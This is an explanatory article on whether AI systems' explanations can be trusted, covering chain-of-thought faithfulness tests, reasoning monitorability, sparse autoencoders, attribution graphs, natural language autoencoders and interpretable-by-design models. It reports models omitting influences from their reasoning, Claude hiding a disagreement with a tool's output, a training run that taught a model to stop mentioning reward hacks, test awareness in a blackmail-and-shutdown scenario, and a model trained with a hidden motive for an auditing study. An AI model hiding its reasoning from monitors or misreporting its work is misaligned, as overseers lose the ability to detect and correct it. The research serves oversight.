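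A more basic objection to the test is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If debts of 46% of income brought the assistant close to refusal and the officer's remark was enough to make it refuse, then "debts too high" is incomplete but true. This objection seems right for close cases, but it is less persuasive for Turpin and colleagues' examples, where the cue led the models to defend wrong answers.

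Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in ordinary answers. One method was to ask whether one thing is larger than another, and then whether the second is larger than the first. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be why the model answered as it did, since it said "yes" regardless of the facts. GPT-4o mini gave contradictory answers to about 13% of the question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on did so for 0.04%. The method detects only unfaithfulness that leads to a contradiction, so the true rates are higher. The measured rates were still far lower than the omission rates in the hint tests, where researchers had deliberately created something to omit.

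### Changing the facts of the case

A hint test checks only one cause, the hint that the researchers added. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) introduces a broader test that compares everything that changes the model's answer with everything the model gives as a reason.

In their method, a language model first lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's age or symptoms, then writes versions of the question in which one concept is changed or removed. The researchers ask the model under test each version many times and measure how much its answers change. They also record how often each concept appears as an influence in its explanations. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures. It is close to 1 if the concepts that affect the answers most also appear most often as influences in the explanations, and close to 0 if there is no relation.

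The test covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with questions about social situations and medicine. On some social questions, a person's identity influenced the answer, but the explanation cited the person's behaviour. On some medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. GPT-3.5, the oldest and weakest of the three, gave the most faithful explanations on the social questions. This may be because more capable models are better at finding reasons that sound respectable.

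Here is how the bank might run the test on one application. All the numbers are invented. On the original file, the assistant recommends refusal in 90 of 100 runs. The bank then changes one feature at a time:

| Change to the file | Refusals in 100 runs | Fall in refusals | Share of original explanations that name the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments cut from 46% to 30% of income | 60 | 30 | 97% |
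| Postcode moved to a richer district | 45 | 45 | 1% |
| One late payment removed | 82 | 8 | 40% |
| Job changed from cleaner to teacher | 87 | 3 | 35% |

The usual explanation has some basis, because the debts do affect the decision. But the postcode affects it more, and the assistant almost never mentions it. The correlation between the last two columns is about −0.15, so the explanations don't help predict what affects the decision.

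If the bank had not thought to change the postcode, it would have had only the other three rows, and the correlation would have been 0.99. The test covers only the features somebody chose to change, so an assistant with a serious hidden bias can get an excellent score. Matton and colleagues reduce this risk by having a model list the concepts, though a model can miss one too. The test also changes features one at a time, so it can understate the effect of two reasons for refusal when either alone would have been enough.

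A simpler variant needs no list of features. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) treated a model's explanation as a prediction of its behaviour and tested it. In one test, they asked a model to edit a text just enough to change the model's verdict, then gave it the edited text in a fresh conversation. If the verdict stayed the same, the model had been wrong about its own behaviour. They also had models black out the words that mattered, then checked whether the models could still reach a verdict. The results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation, so they concluded that self-explanations "should not be trusted in general".

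The bank could ask its assistant which single change would lead to approval, make that change and run the file again. The answer is close to what an applicant wants to know, and the test takes only a few runs. However, if lower debts would also be enough for approval, the test would not reveal the postcode's influence.

### When the model has to write its work down

The hints in most of these tests are easy to use. A model given the hint "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" can choose A without writing anything about the hint. Because the hint is so easy to leave out, these tests may underestimate how well a model's stated reasons match its decisions on harder tasks.

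Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next one. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back from its context. The text is then part of the computation, so errors in it should lead to a wrong answer.

Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR tested this idea in August 2025. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, they replaced the easy hints with ones that took work to decode. The models could rarely use these hints without writing out the decoding in their reasoning. Even when a model used a simple hint without acknowledging it, another model could usually detect the hint's influence from the reasoning. That may be enough for monitoring models for misbehaviour.

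Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning to test whether the model relies on it. If the answer stays the same after they insert a mistake, the model didn't depend on that step. According to *Lie to Me*, researchers in an early study of Claude models cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it and inserted mistakes. The results varied with the model and the task. Customers of the hosted services can't run this test because they never receive the raw reasoning.

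The loan assistant can compare 46% with a limit of 40% without any written work, so what it writes about the comparison may have played no part in its decision. Assessing a self-employed applicant with irregular income from several sources takes many steps. If the assistant writes that average monthly income is €3,100 and uses that figure to work out the debt ratio, the text is probably part of how it reached its recommendation. But a preference for richer postcodes needs no arithmetic, so it could change the recommendation after a long and correct calculation without appearing in the text.

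### Will reasoning stay readable?

Safety researchers rely on written reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour, and they call the property they need monitorability. OpenAI defines this as how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because reasoning can omit many influences on an answer and still reveal a plan to cheat. Reasoning can also be accurate in what it states but leave out the one factor a monitor needs.

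In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported on two abilities that make monitoring harder. One is solving problems without writing any reasoning, which improved as models got better at predicting text and after some changes to their architecture. The other is controllability, or how well a model can shape its reasoning on demand. Both reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and training on text that other models wrote can increase controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models "will become harder to monitor" through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

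Controllability is a problem for other companies besides OpenAI. In October, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a controllability benchmark than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

In September, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses one of these architectural changes, "recurrent depth", which lets a model run some of its computation repeatedly before it writes anything. This raises the limit on how much the model can work out without writing it down. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, was "extremely concerned" but didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). His colleague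 Ryan Greenblatt worried that OpenAI would scale the technique up until a model did almost all its reasoning where people couldn't read it.

Astra's use of the technique is reportedly limited. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that preserving chain-of-thought monitoring was "a core goal of our current research program". Two months later, he co-wrote the study predicting that monitoring will get harder. The two statements are compatible, but together they suggest that the case for trusting written reasoning is stronger for today's models than it will be for their successors.

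### Google's accidental experiment

Developers can also make a model's reasoning less faithful by rewarding or penalizing how that reasoning is written during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a clear example. During one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) to the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

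A model can avoid such a penalty in two ways. It can stop taking shortcuts, or it can stop writing about them. Cheng quotes the figures:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26% increase applies to shortcuts as a whole, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run there were 126 at the end. The number the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it discussed openly would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded an improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

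Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the silence about shortcuts, rather than something else about the training. The penalized run was small and didn't contribute to any product, so the exact rates may not carry over to Gemini 4.

A bank with good intentions could make the same mistake by deliberately marking down every explanation that mentioned a postcode when it fine-tuned its assistant. The assistant might learn to ignore postcodes, or it might still use them and learn to leave them out of its explanations. The bank could tell which had happened only by changing the postcodes in test files and comparing the number of refusals.

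### Omission, invention and lossy summaries

A refusal that gives only the debts as its reason can be wrong in several ways, and each calls for a different check.

The assistant may have omitted a cause. In that case, the debts affected the decision, but so did the postcode or the officer's remark. Hint tests measure this fault, which appears to be common. An applicant who reduces their debts will get closer to approval but may still be refused.

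The assistant may instead have invented a cause, in which case the debts made no difference to the refusal. Models can also invent a method, as when one describes adding numbers the way schoolchildren do although its activations show a different process. Hint tests aren't designed to detect inventions, so a model can pass by mentioning the hint and still give a second reason that played no part in its answer. Changing the facts of the case can expose both omitted and invented reasons, because it shows which facts affect the decision.

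The third possibility is that the assistant's reasoning did mention the postcode and the summary left it out. Anthropic describes its summaries as preserving the "key ideas" of Claude's thinking, but the model that writes the summary may omit a single remark about a postcode among 20,000 tokens because it seems minor. Sometimes there is no summary. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply to developers describes missing summaries from OpenAI's older o3 models as "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the model has access to tools.

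It is hard for outsiders to measure how much summaries lose, because they would need the original text. Each of Claude's responses includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which developers send back so that the model can continue a conversation. The bank could store that copy with every refused application, but it could not read it.

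## What can be read from inside the model?

Even if the bank could decrypt that copy, it would find only what the model wrote. The activations behind the text are numbers, and anyone who runs a model on their own computers can record all of them, but it is hard to work out what they mean. Researchers can split activations into named parts, trace how those parts lead to an answer, or train another model to describe them in English. Like a citation, these readings can mislead by pointing to something real that had no effect on the answer.

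### Splitting activations into features

The obvious place to start is the neuron, a small unit inside a layer that outputs a single number. Early researchers found that some neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which makes a model harder to read. The most famous, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, with the patterns overlapping.

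A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo the overlap. It converts an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, then rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat{h} = W_2 f + b_2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The tables $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ are what the SAE learns, and each column of $W_2$ is the pattern for one feature. Training minimises

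$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first part is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is the same kind of penalty as in ContextCite, so only a few features describe each activation. A large SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to label. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from EleutherAI, describes software that uses a language model to write the labels and then scores their quality.

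The penalty affects what an analyst sees. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and an SAE had learned three features: heavy debt, with the pattern $(1, 0)$; missed payments, $(0, 1)$; and poor postcode, $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the activation is $(3, 4)$, the SAE can rebuild it exactly from 3 units of heavy debt and 4 of missed payments, or from 5 units of poor postcode. The penalty favours the postcode because its total strength is 5 rather than 7. The analyst would conclude that the activation represented where the applicant lived, although heavy debt and missed payments fit the numbers just as well. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so exact coincidences are rare, but the penalty still favours a short description, and later layers of the model may use the activation differently.

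In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested whether a model depends on features that look important. GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million weights, had to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". On average, the model scored the correct name 3.7 higher than the wrong one. Munigety found SAE features that were far more active when a particular name was the right answer. Switching one off reduced the model's preference for that name by 0.7. But when Munigety switched off fifteen together, the model still got 98% of the sentences right.

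Those fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so the remaining variation presumably carried information about the names too. The features that distinguished names most sharply tended to affect the answer less. Munigety argues that this is typical of real language models, but results from one small model on one task can't establish that. Still, a bank that saw a "heavy debt" feature become active before a refusal would need to test whether switching it off changed the decision before calling it the reason.

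SAEs also leave out some of the information in a model's activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at a single layer with an SAE's rebuilt version usually leaves the model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is about two years old and concerned the best SAEs of the time.

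### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A list of active features doesn't show which of them led to the answer. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are an attempt to show this for one prompt at a time:

1. Researchers train a substitute for the model's neurons, made of sparse features like those of an SAE. They add back whatever the substitute gets wrong on the prompt, so that the output stays the same.
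2. They hold fixed the attention that moves information between tokens. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then its strength multiplied by the strength of the connection.
3. Starting from the answer, they follow these effects backwards and discard the weak ones.
4. They suppress some of the remaining features in the original model to check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

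Anthropic's best-known example is Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "36+59=". The graph has two main paths. In the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they make 95 the most probable answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

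When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, as taught in schools. That method is correct, but the graph shows no carrying. The explanation is therefore plausible but unfaithful. Claude presumably learned to describe addition from people's explanations, and learned to add by getting sums right in training. The same explanation might be accurate for a sum so long that Claude had to write out each column.

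A later case is closer to what a business would worry about. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a code-running tool that returned 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement, so anyone reading the answer would have assumed that it came from the tool. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the research, an attribution graph showed that a feature for "ends in 91", from the original problem, outweighed one for "ends in 92", from the tool. The researchers got the idea from a newer method that put Claude's activations into words, then used the graph to check it.

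### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced that method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) rebuilds activations, as an SAE does, but it uses a passage of English in place of a list of feature strengths. It needs three copies of the same model:

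1. The target is the model under study. It reads some text, and the researchers record an activation at one layer, typically about two thirds of the way through. They never change this copy.
2. The verbaliser receives the activation and writes an explanation of it.
3. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training rewards the verbaliser, and corrects the reconstructor, according to how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. In symbols, it minimises

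$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\bigr\|^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the explanation that the verbaliser AV writes, AR is the reconstructor, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many activations and explanations.

This formula doesn't reward true statements, or even English, so the verbaliser could invent a private code that only the reconstructor understood. To prevent this, the researchers first train it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to "imagine the internal processing of a hypothetical language model". They then penalise it for drifting far from that style. The finished NLAs capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, up from 30% to 40% before the main training. Translating an explanation into French doesn't spoil the reconstruction, which suggests that the information is in the meaning and not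 in a code. But the explanations sound like someone thinking aloud partly because the verbaliser was trained on Opus 4.5's imagined account of how a model thinks.

The researchers can test an explanation by editing it. In one example, Claude has to continue a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude starts the next one, the explanation mentions a plan to finish with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with two related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They added the difference between the two activations to Claude's own activation at that point. About half the time, Claude's line then used "mouse" and "house" instead of "rabbit" and "habit".

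In a second example, a user asked for an odd number, while the system's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and wrote nothing about a reward, but the explanation did mention it. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference to the activation, Claude switched to odd numbers. This is another use of the intervention test, and it is good evidence that the explanation had captured something that affected the answer.

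### Signs that Claude recognises a test

Developers test models in invented situations and need to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises the test. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and it has information it could use to blackmail the engineer. In some runs where Claude behaved well and wrote nothing about testing, the NLA's explanation included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

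Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the explanations contained signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding tasks, and in 16% of cases in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. In the second test, Claude never mentioned any suspicion in its own writing. The explanations contained signs of test awareness in under 1% of real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

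The gap is too large to be chance, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, people use claude.ai for many things besides coding, so real coding requests would be a fairer baseline. Second, the verbaliser is a copy of Claude, so if the activation holds information about a well-known piece of public code, the verbaliser might itself infer that the task is a benchmark. Editing the sentence about testing and applying the difference, as the researchers did with the reward, would show whether such a belief affects Claude's behaviour.

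NLAs also helped auditors look for a hidden motive. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to act on rumours about which behaviours training rewards, which led it to put chocolate in every recipe, ask for tips and break coding conventions. Automated auditors had to find the single motive behind these habits. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

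The auditors in this comparison had no access to the training data. According to the commentary, when they could search it, plain keyword search beat every other tool, because the invented documents used to plant the motive were easy to find. The researchers also had to train a second NLA, because the first, which read a layer two thirds of the way through the model, revealed the odd habits but missed the motive. The second, which succeeded, read the middle layer, where earlier work had already located the relevant features. Auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have such earlier work to guide their choice of layer.

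In the most convincing practical use, NLA explanations helped researchers trace a fault to the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, someone unhappy and with a glass of vodka wrote in English at three in the morning, and Claude replied in Russian. The explanations suggested that the user's first language was Russian even at tokens before the word "vodka". Guided by the explanations, researchers searched the training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

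### Good reconstructions with false sentences

NLA explanations sometimes include plainly false details. For example, one explanation included the quote "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain those words. Anyone with the original text can catch that mistake, but explanations could also include false statements about the model's reasoning, which can't be checked against the text. The rate of verifiably false claims stays roughly the same as training improves the reconstructions.

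An explanation can score well despite containing a false sentence because the score covers the whole explanation. Suppose the verbaliser outputs, "The applicant's debts are high. The postcode suggests a risky borrower." If the reconstructor has learned to use the first sentence and ignore the second, the rebuilt activation will be just as good whether or not the second is true. An analyst could delete one sentence at a time to see which ones the reconstruction needs. Even if it needs a sentence, that shows only that the activation holds the information, and later layers may never use it.

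Specific claims are wrong more often than general ones. In one case, the name of a particular Korean chronicle was less reliable than the broader idea of Korean historical records. Claims that recur over several tokens are also more reliable than those that appear once. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

The computation required is a further limit. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Anthropic says this makes the method impractical for monitoring a model throughout its training. If the method came to need little computation, the commentary warns, a developer could reward a model for activations that looked harmless in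 translation. That might teach the model to hide the harmful ones, much as Google's accidental penalty taught a model to stop writing about shortcuts.

### Reading a loan recommendation

*First credible LLM explainability mechanism in 3 years*, written by the makers of a tool called nla-audit, describes using the tool on a loan decision. They asked Llama 3.3 70B about an applicant with a credit score of 800 and six months in their current job who wanted $50,000 to start a business. The prompt also mentioned that the applicant was a long-time customer of the bank. Llama recommended conditional approval. The tool flagged six of the 20 tokens it examined for sycophancy, which here means going along with what the user seems to want. According to the quoted readings, the model was treating the customer's loyalty as a point in favour of the loan.

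The makers then removed the remark about loyalty from the prompt and told the model to apply the bank's policy without weighing the customer relationship. This time Llama recommended refusal and the flags disappeared. The makers concluded that the prompt's framing had caused the first recommendation.

The example doesn't support that conclusion. The tool's loan demonstration runs on stored data, and at least one reading in the post can't describe an activation. The reading for the word "decline" in the second run includes "The prompt rewrite removed the sycophancy lever". The second run did not include the first prompt, so the model's activations could not contain the fact that anyone had rewritten it.

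The other readings have problems too. The makers quote two flags, one on the first token and one five tokens later, but they also say the tool excludes readings of the first ten tokens because they are unreliable. The tool flags readings by matching keywords, so a word like "accommodating" can trigger a flag. The makers explain another reading as a comparison between the applicant's six months in the job and a policy minimum of 24 months, but the prompt they quote contains no such minimum. If Llama did apply one, it either made up the rule or remembered it from training, and its supposedly better answer was to refuse the loan under a policy the bank might not have.

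The bank would need to run the model live and change one thing at a time. It could ask for a recommendation 100 times with the sentence about loyalty and 100 times without it, then count the approvals. As a control, it could do the same with a sentence that shouldn't matter. The makers changed the whole prompt, so their test can't show which change reversed the recommendation.

If loyalty did make a difference, the bank could then test the reading itself by editing the passage about loyalty, applying the resulting difference to the activation, and checking whether approvals fell more than after a random change of the same size. Such a drop still wouldn't prove sycophancy, since lenders may have good reasons to consider how long they have known a customer.

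Deleting the sentence would have exposed the influence of loyalty without an NLA. A reading of the activations is more useful when a file contains hundreds of details and nobody knows which one to delete. The makers describe the readings as "hypotheses to verify". Their tool works only with open models that have a published NLA, so it can't read Claude or GPT.

### Training a model to predict itself

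NLA training has no correct explanations to learn from. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran experiments on a model first, so that they knew the right answers, and then trained models to give those answers in words. They used three kinds of question:

- What kind of text activates this feature?
- If we replace this activation with one from another sentence, will the output change, and to what? For example, an activation from "Rome is the capital of" might turn "France" into "Italy".
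- If we remove this hint from a multiple-choice question, will the answer change, and to what?

For the last two, they compared how well trained copies of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B predicted what would happen to the original Qwen3-8B, counting only completely correct answers.

| Model giving the explanation | Replaced activations | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
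| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Qwen was better than Llama at explaining Qwen, by 10 points on replaced activations and 25 points on hints. Without training, Qwen was almost useless at explaining itself. It predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, but the answer changed in about half of the cases. Models in the hint tests failed in the same way when they left hints out of their reasoning.

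Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to "privileged access", meaning that a model can draw on its own internals when it explains itself. Their results for features suggest, though, that a close relative can do as well as the model itself. When the task was to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of that model scored 76 out of 100, while the older Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions both scored 77. Qwen scored 70, and a Llama nearly nine times as large scored 74 at best. The advantage seems to come from having activations similar to the target's, as Li and colleagues also argue.

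The result for hints may not require access to the model's internals. A copy of Qwen could work out what it would answer without the hint and report that, just as a person can predict their own choice without knowing what happens in their brain. A bank gains little from this kind of prediction, because it can delete the loan officer's remark and run the assistant again to get the actual answer. An explainer that is wrong one time in six could still help to choose which of many details to test. Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations by experiment when the stakes are high.

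### What Silico offers

Few companies employ people who can train SAEs or trace circuits. Goodfire's Silico, released in April 2026, is for developers who want to use these methods without building them. Goodfire says developers can use it to split a model into features and see which features drive a prediction. An AI agent plans and runs experiments and returns the results. According to *Mechanistic interpretability is moving from research idea toward product category*, an article based on MIT Technology Review's reporting, developers can also start using Silico when they assemble the training data, and can adjust a model's behaviour during training.

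If the bank trained its own model, an engineer could use a tool like this to look for features that respond to postcodes, suppress them and count how many recommendations change. The engineer could then look for the training examples behind the problem before the next round of training.

The article gives no figures for how well Silico works and cautions that real developers still need to test Goodfire's claims. A good test would resemble Anthropic's auditing game. Researchers would plant faults in several models and give two groups of engineers, one using Silico and one using ordinary tests, the same amount of time to find and fix them.

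### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers developed SAEs because they had given up on reading neurons directly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that they gave up too soon. Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, helped produce the original evidence for superposition while studying InceptionV1, but now thinks that evidence was misread. In this view, the neuron that responds to both cats and cars is responding to a V shape they share.

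Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with improvements other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer of the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. This shows that a network can do the same job without mixing features together in its neurons, though the original may still have mixed them. In 2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reported that SAEs had found features in the original model that weren't apparent from single neurons, including detectors for curves at angles that researchers had thought were missing.

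The essay makes bolder claims about language models. A neuron can output a positive or a negative number, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata could not yet explain 2% to 4%. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model as interpretable. Part of the difference comes from what counts as one job. Early in training, one neuron detected the letters "iy". It later detected "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself" as well. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call those inputs unrelated. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds.

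In November, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which each token passes through only a few selected groups of neurons, called experts. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' outputs to zero for each token, and the model's average error in predicting text (its loss) rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched neurons off and replaced their strong outputs with ones predicted from the descriptions, they recovered 73% of the repairable damage.

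The 95% figure comes from a fairly easy test. Random text seldom mentions Colorado, so a description such as "Colorado" will easily separate passages that activate a Colorado neuron from random ones. Separating them from passages about Utah would be harder. The 73% figure is better evidence because it measures whether the descriptions are good enough for the model to run on.

### The objections

Many researchers were enthusiastic about Cammarata's essay, but three prominent ones were not. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) relays their responses from MIT Technology Review. Christopher Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected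 that the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

All three responded to the essay before the technical paper came out. The paper answers part of Potts's objection, since its claims about one model now rest on measurements. It doesn't answer Hilton's, because knowing what 90% of a model's neurons respond to isn't enough to explain its behaviour, which depends on how the neurons combine. Cammarata accepts that some people took the essay too far and that the role of combinations is still an open question.

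Nanda's team had already lowered its ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and others at DeepMind explained that they had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to solving particular safety problems. By that standard, readable neurons matter only if they help solve such a problem.

Other groups' results support the view that researchers abandoned neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and traces circuits directly through them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. For example, one neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things,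 the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The two sides may also be partly describing different parts of the model. Linsefors expects concepts to overlap in the activations that pass from layer to layer, but not in the neurons (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026). If that is right, NLAs and many SAEs, which read the activations between layers, would still be necessary even if every neuron were readable.

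The number of neurons is a separate problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's test to 23 models and measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in its error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A tool like an attribution graph could narrow these down to the ones that mattered for a given answer. The 2.9% is an average over a lot of text, so it could hide a large change in something rare, such as whether the model refuses a loan.

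The choice of text also matters because people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody foresaw, as the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out. The post proposes trying Goodfire's methods on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from its context. It also suggests judging any explanation of a model's behaviour by whether it predicts that behaviour better than reading the prompt does. For example, a loan officer who reads a file full of debts can already guess that the assistant will recommend refusal. To meet this standard, a reading of the assistant's neurons would have to predict the cases the officer gets wrong, such as a refusal that depends on the postcode.

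## Can a model be built so that it is explainable?

The methods described so far look for readable parts in models that weren't trained to have them. Guide Labs instead chooses a set of concepts before training, then trains the model to represent them where software can read them. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights built this way.

### The case against explaining a model afterwards

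In its technical paper, Guide Labs argues that normal training rewards a model only for good predictions, so nothing pushes its activations into a form that people can read. Features that researchers find after training may play no part in the model's answer and may also be unstable. The paper cites work by Korznikov and colleagues, who reported that retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random start produces a different set of features.

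Guide Labs points out that two models can be equally accurate and still have contradictory explanations for the same input. It therefore fixes the list of concepts in advance, so that the explanations from every training run use the same concepts. This makes models easier to compare, but two models could still weight the same concepts differently.

The company accepts that explaining a finished model can work, but objects that nothing guarantees it will and that a developer has to test each explanation separately.

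### Labelling the training text

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Guide Labs built one with a system called Atlas:

1. Software split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, mostly of about 150 tokens, and a language model wrote short tags for each chunk.
2. Other software grouped 14 million different tags by meaning, dropped incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. A language model named the groups that remained, which left about 33,700 concepts.
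3. A smaller model learned from these examples to label the rest of the training text.

To check whether the concepts meant something to people, Guide Labs took 100 of them and showed volunteers only the words most typical of each. The volunteers recognised a concept in 55% of their responses and found 17% incoherent. In a second test, on 34 concepts, they rated the names from Atlas about as highly as names other people wrote.

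On a scale from 1 to 5, a language model rated the relevance of the final labels at 2.94 on average, compared with 3.50 for the concepts taken from the original tags. Steerling therefore learned from many labels that fit their text only loosely.

### Splitting the last activation into parts

Steerling is a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but Steerling starts with a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in, beginning with the one it is most confident about. The concept design doesn't depend on diffusion, and Guide Labs has also used it in smaller models that write from left to right.

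A normal model uses the last layer's activation, $h$, directly to score every possible token. Steerling first rewrites it as a sum:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

- $K_i$ is a list of numbers that represents supervised concept $i$, one of those that Atlas named. $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is how active the concept is.
- $U_j$ and $u_j$ do the same for discovered concepts, about 101,000 patterns that the model finds for itself.
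- $\varepsilon$ is the residual, whatever remains of $h$ after subtracting both kinds of concept.

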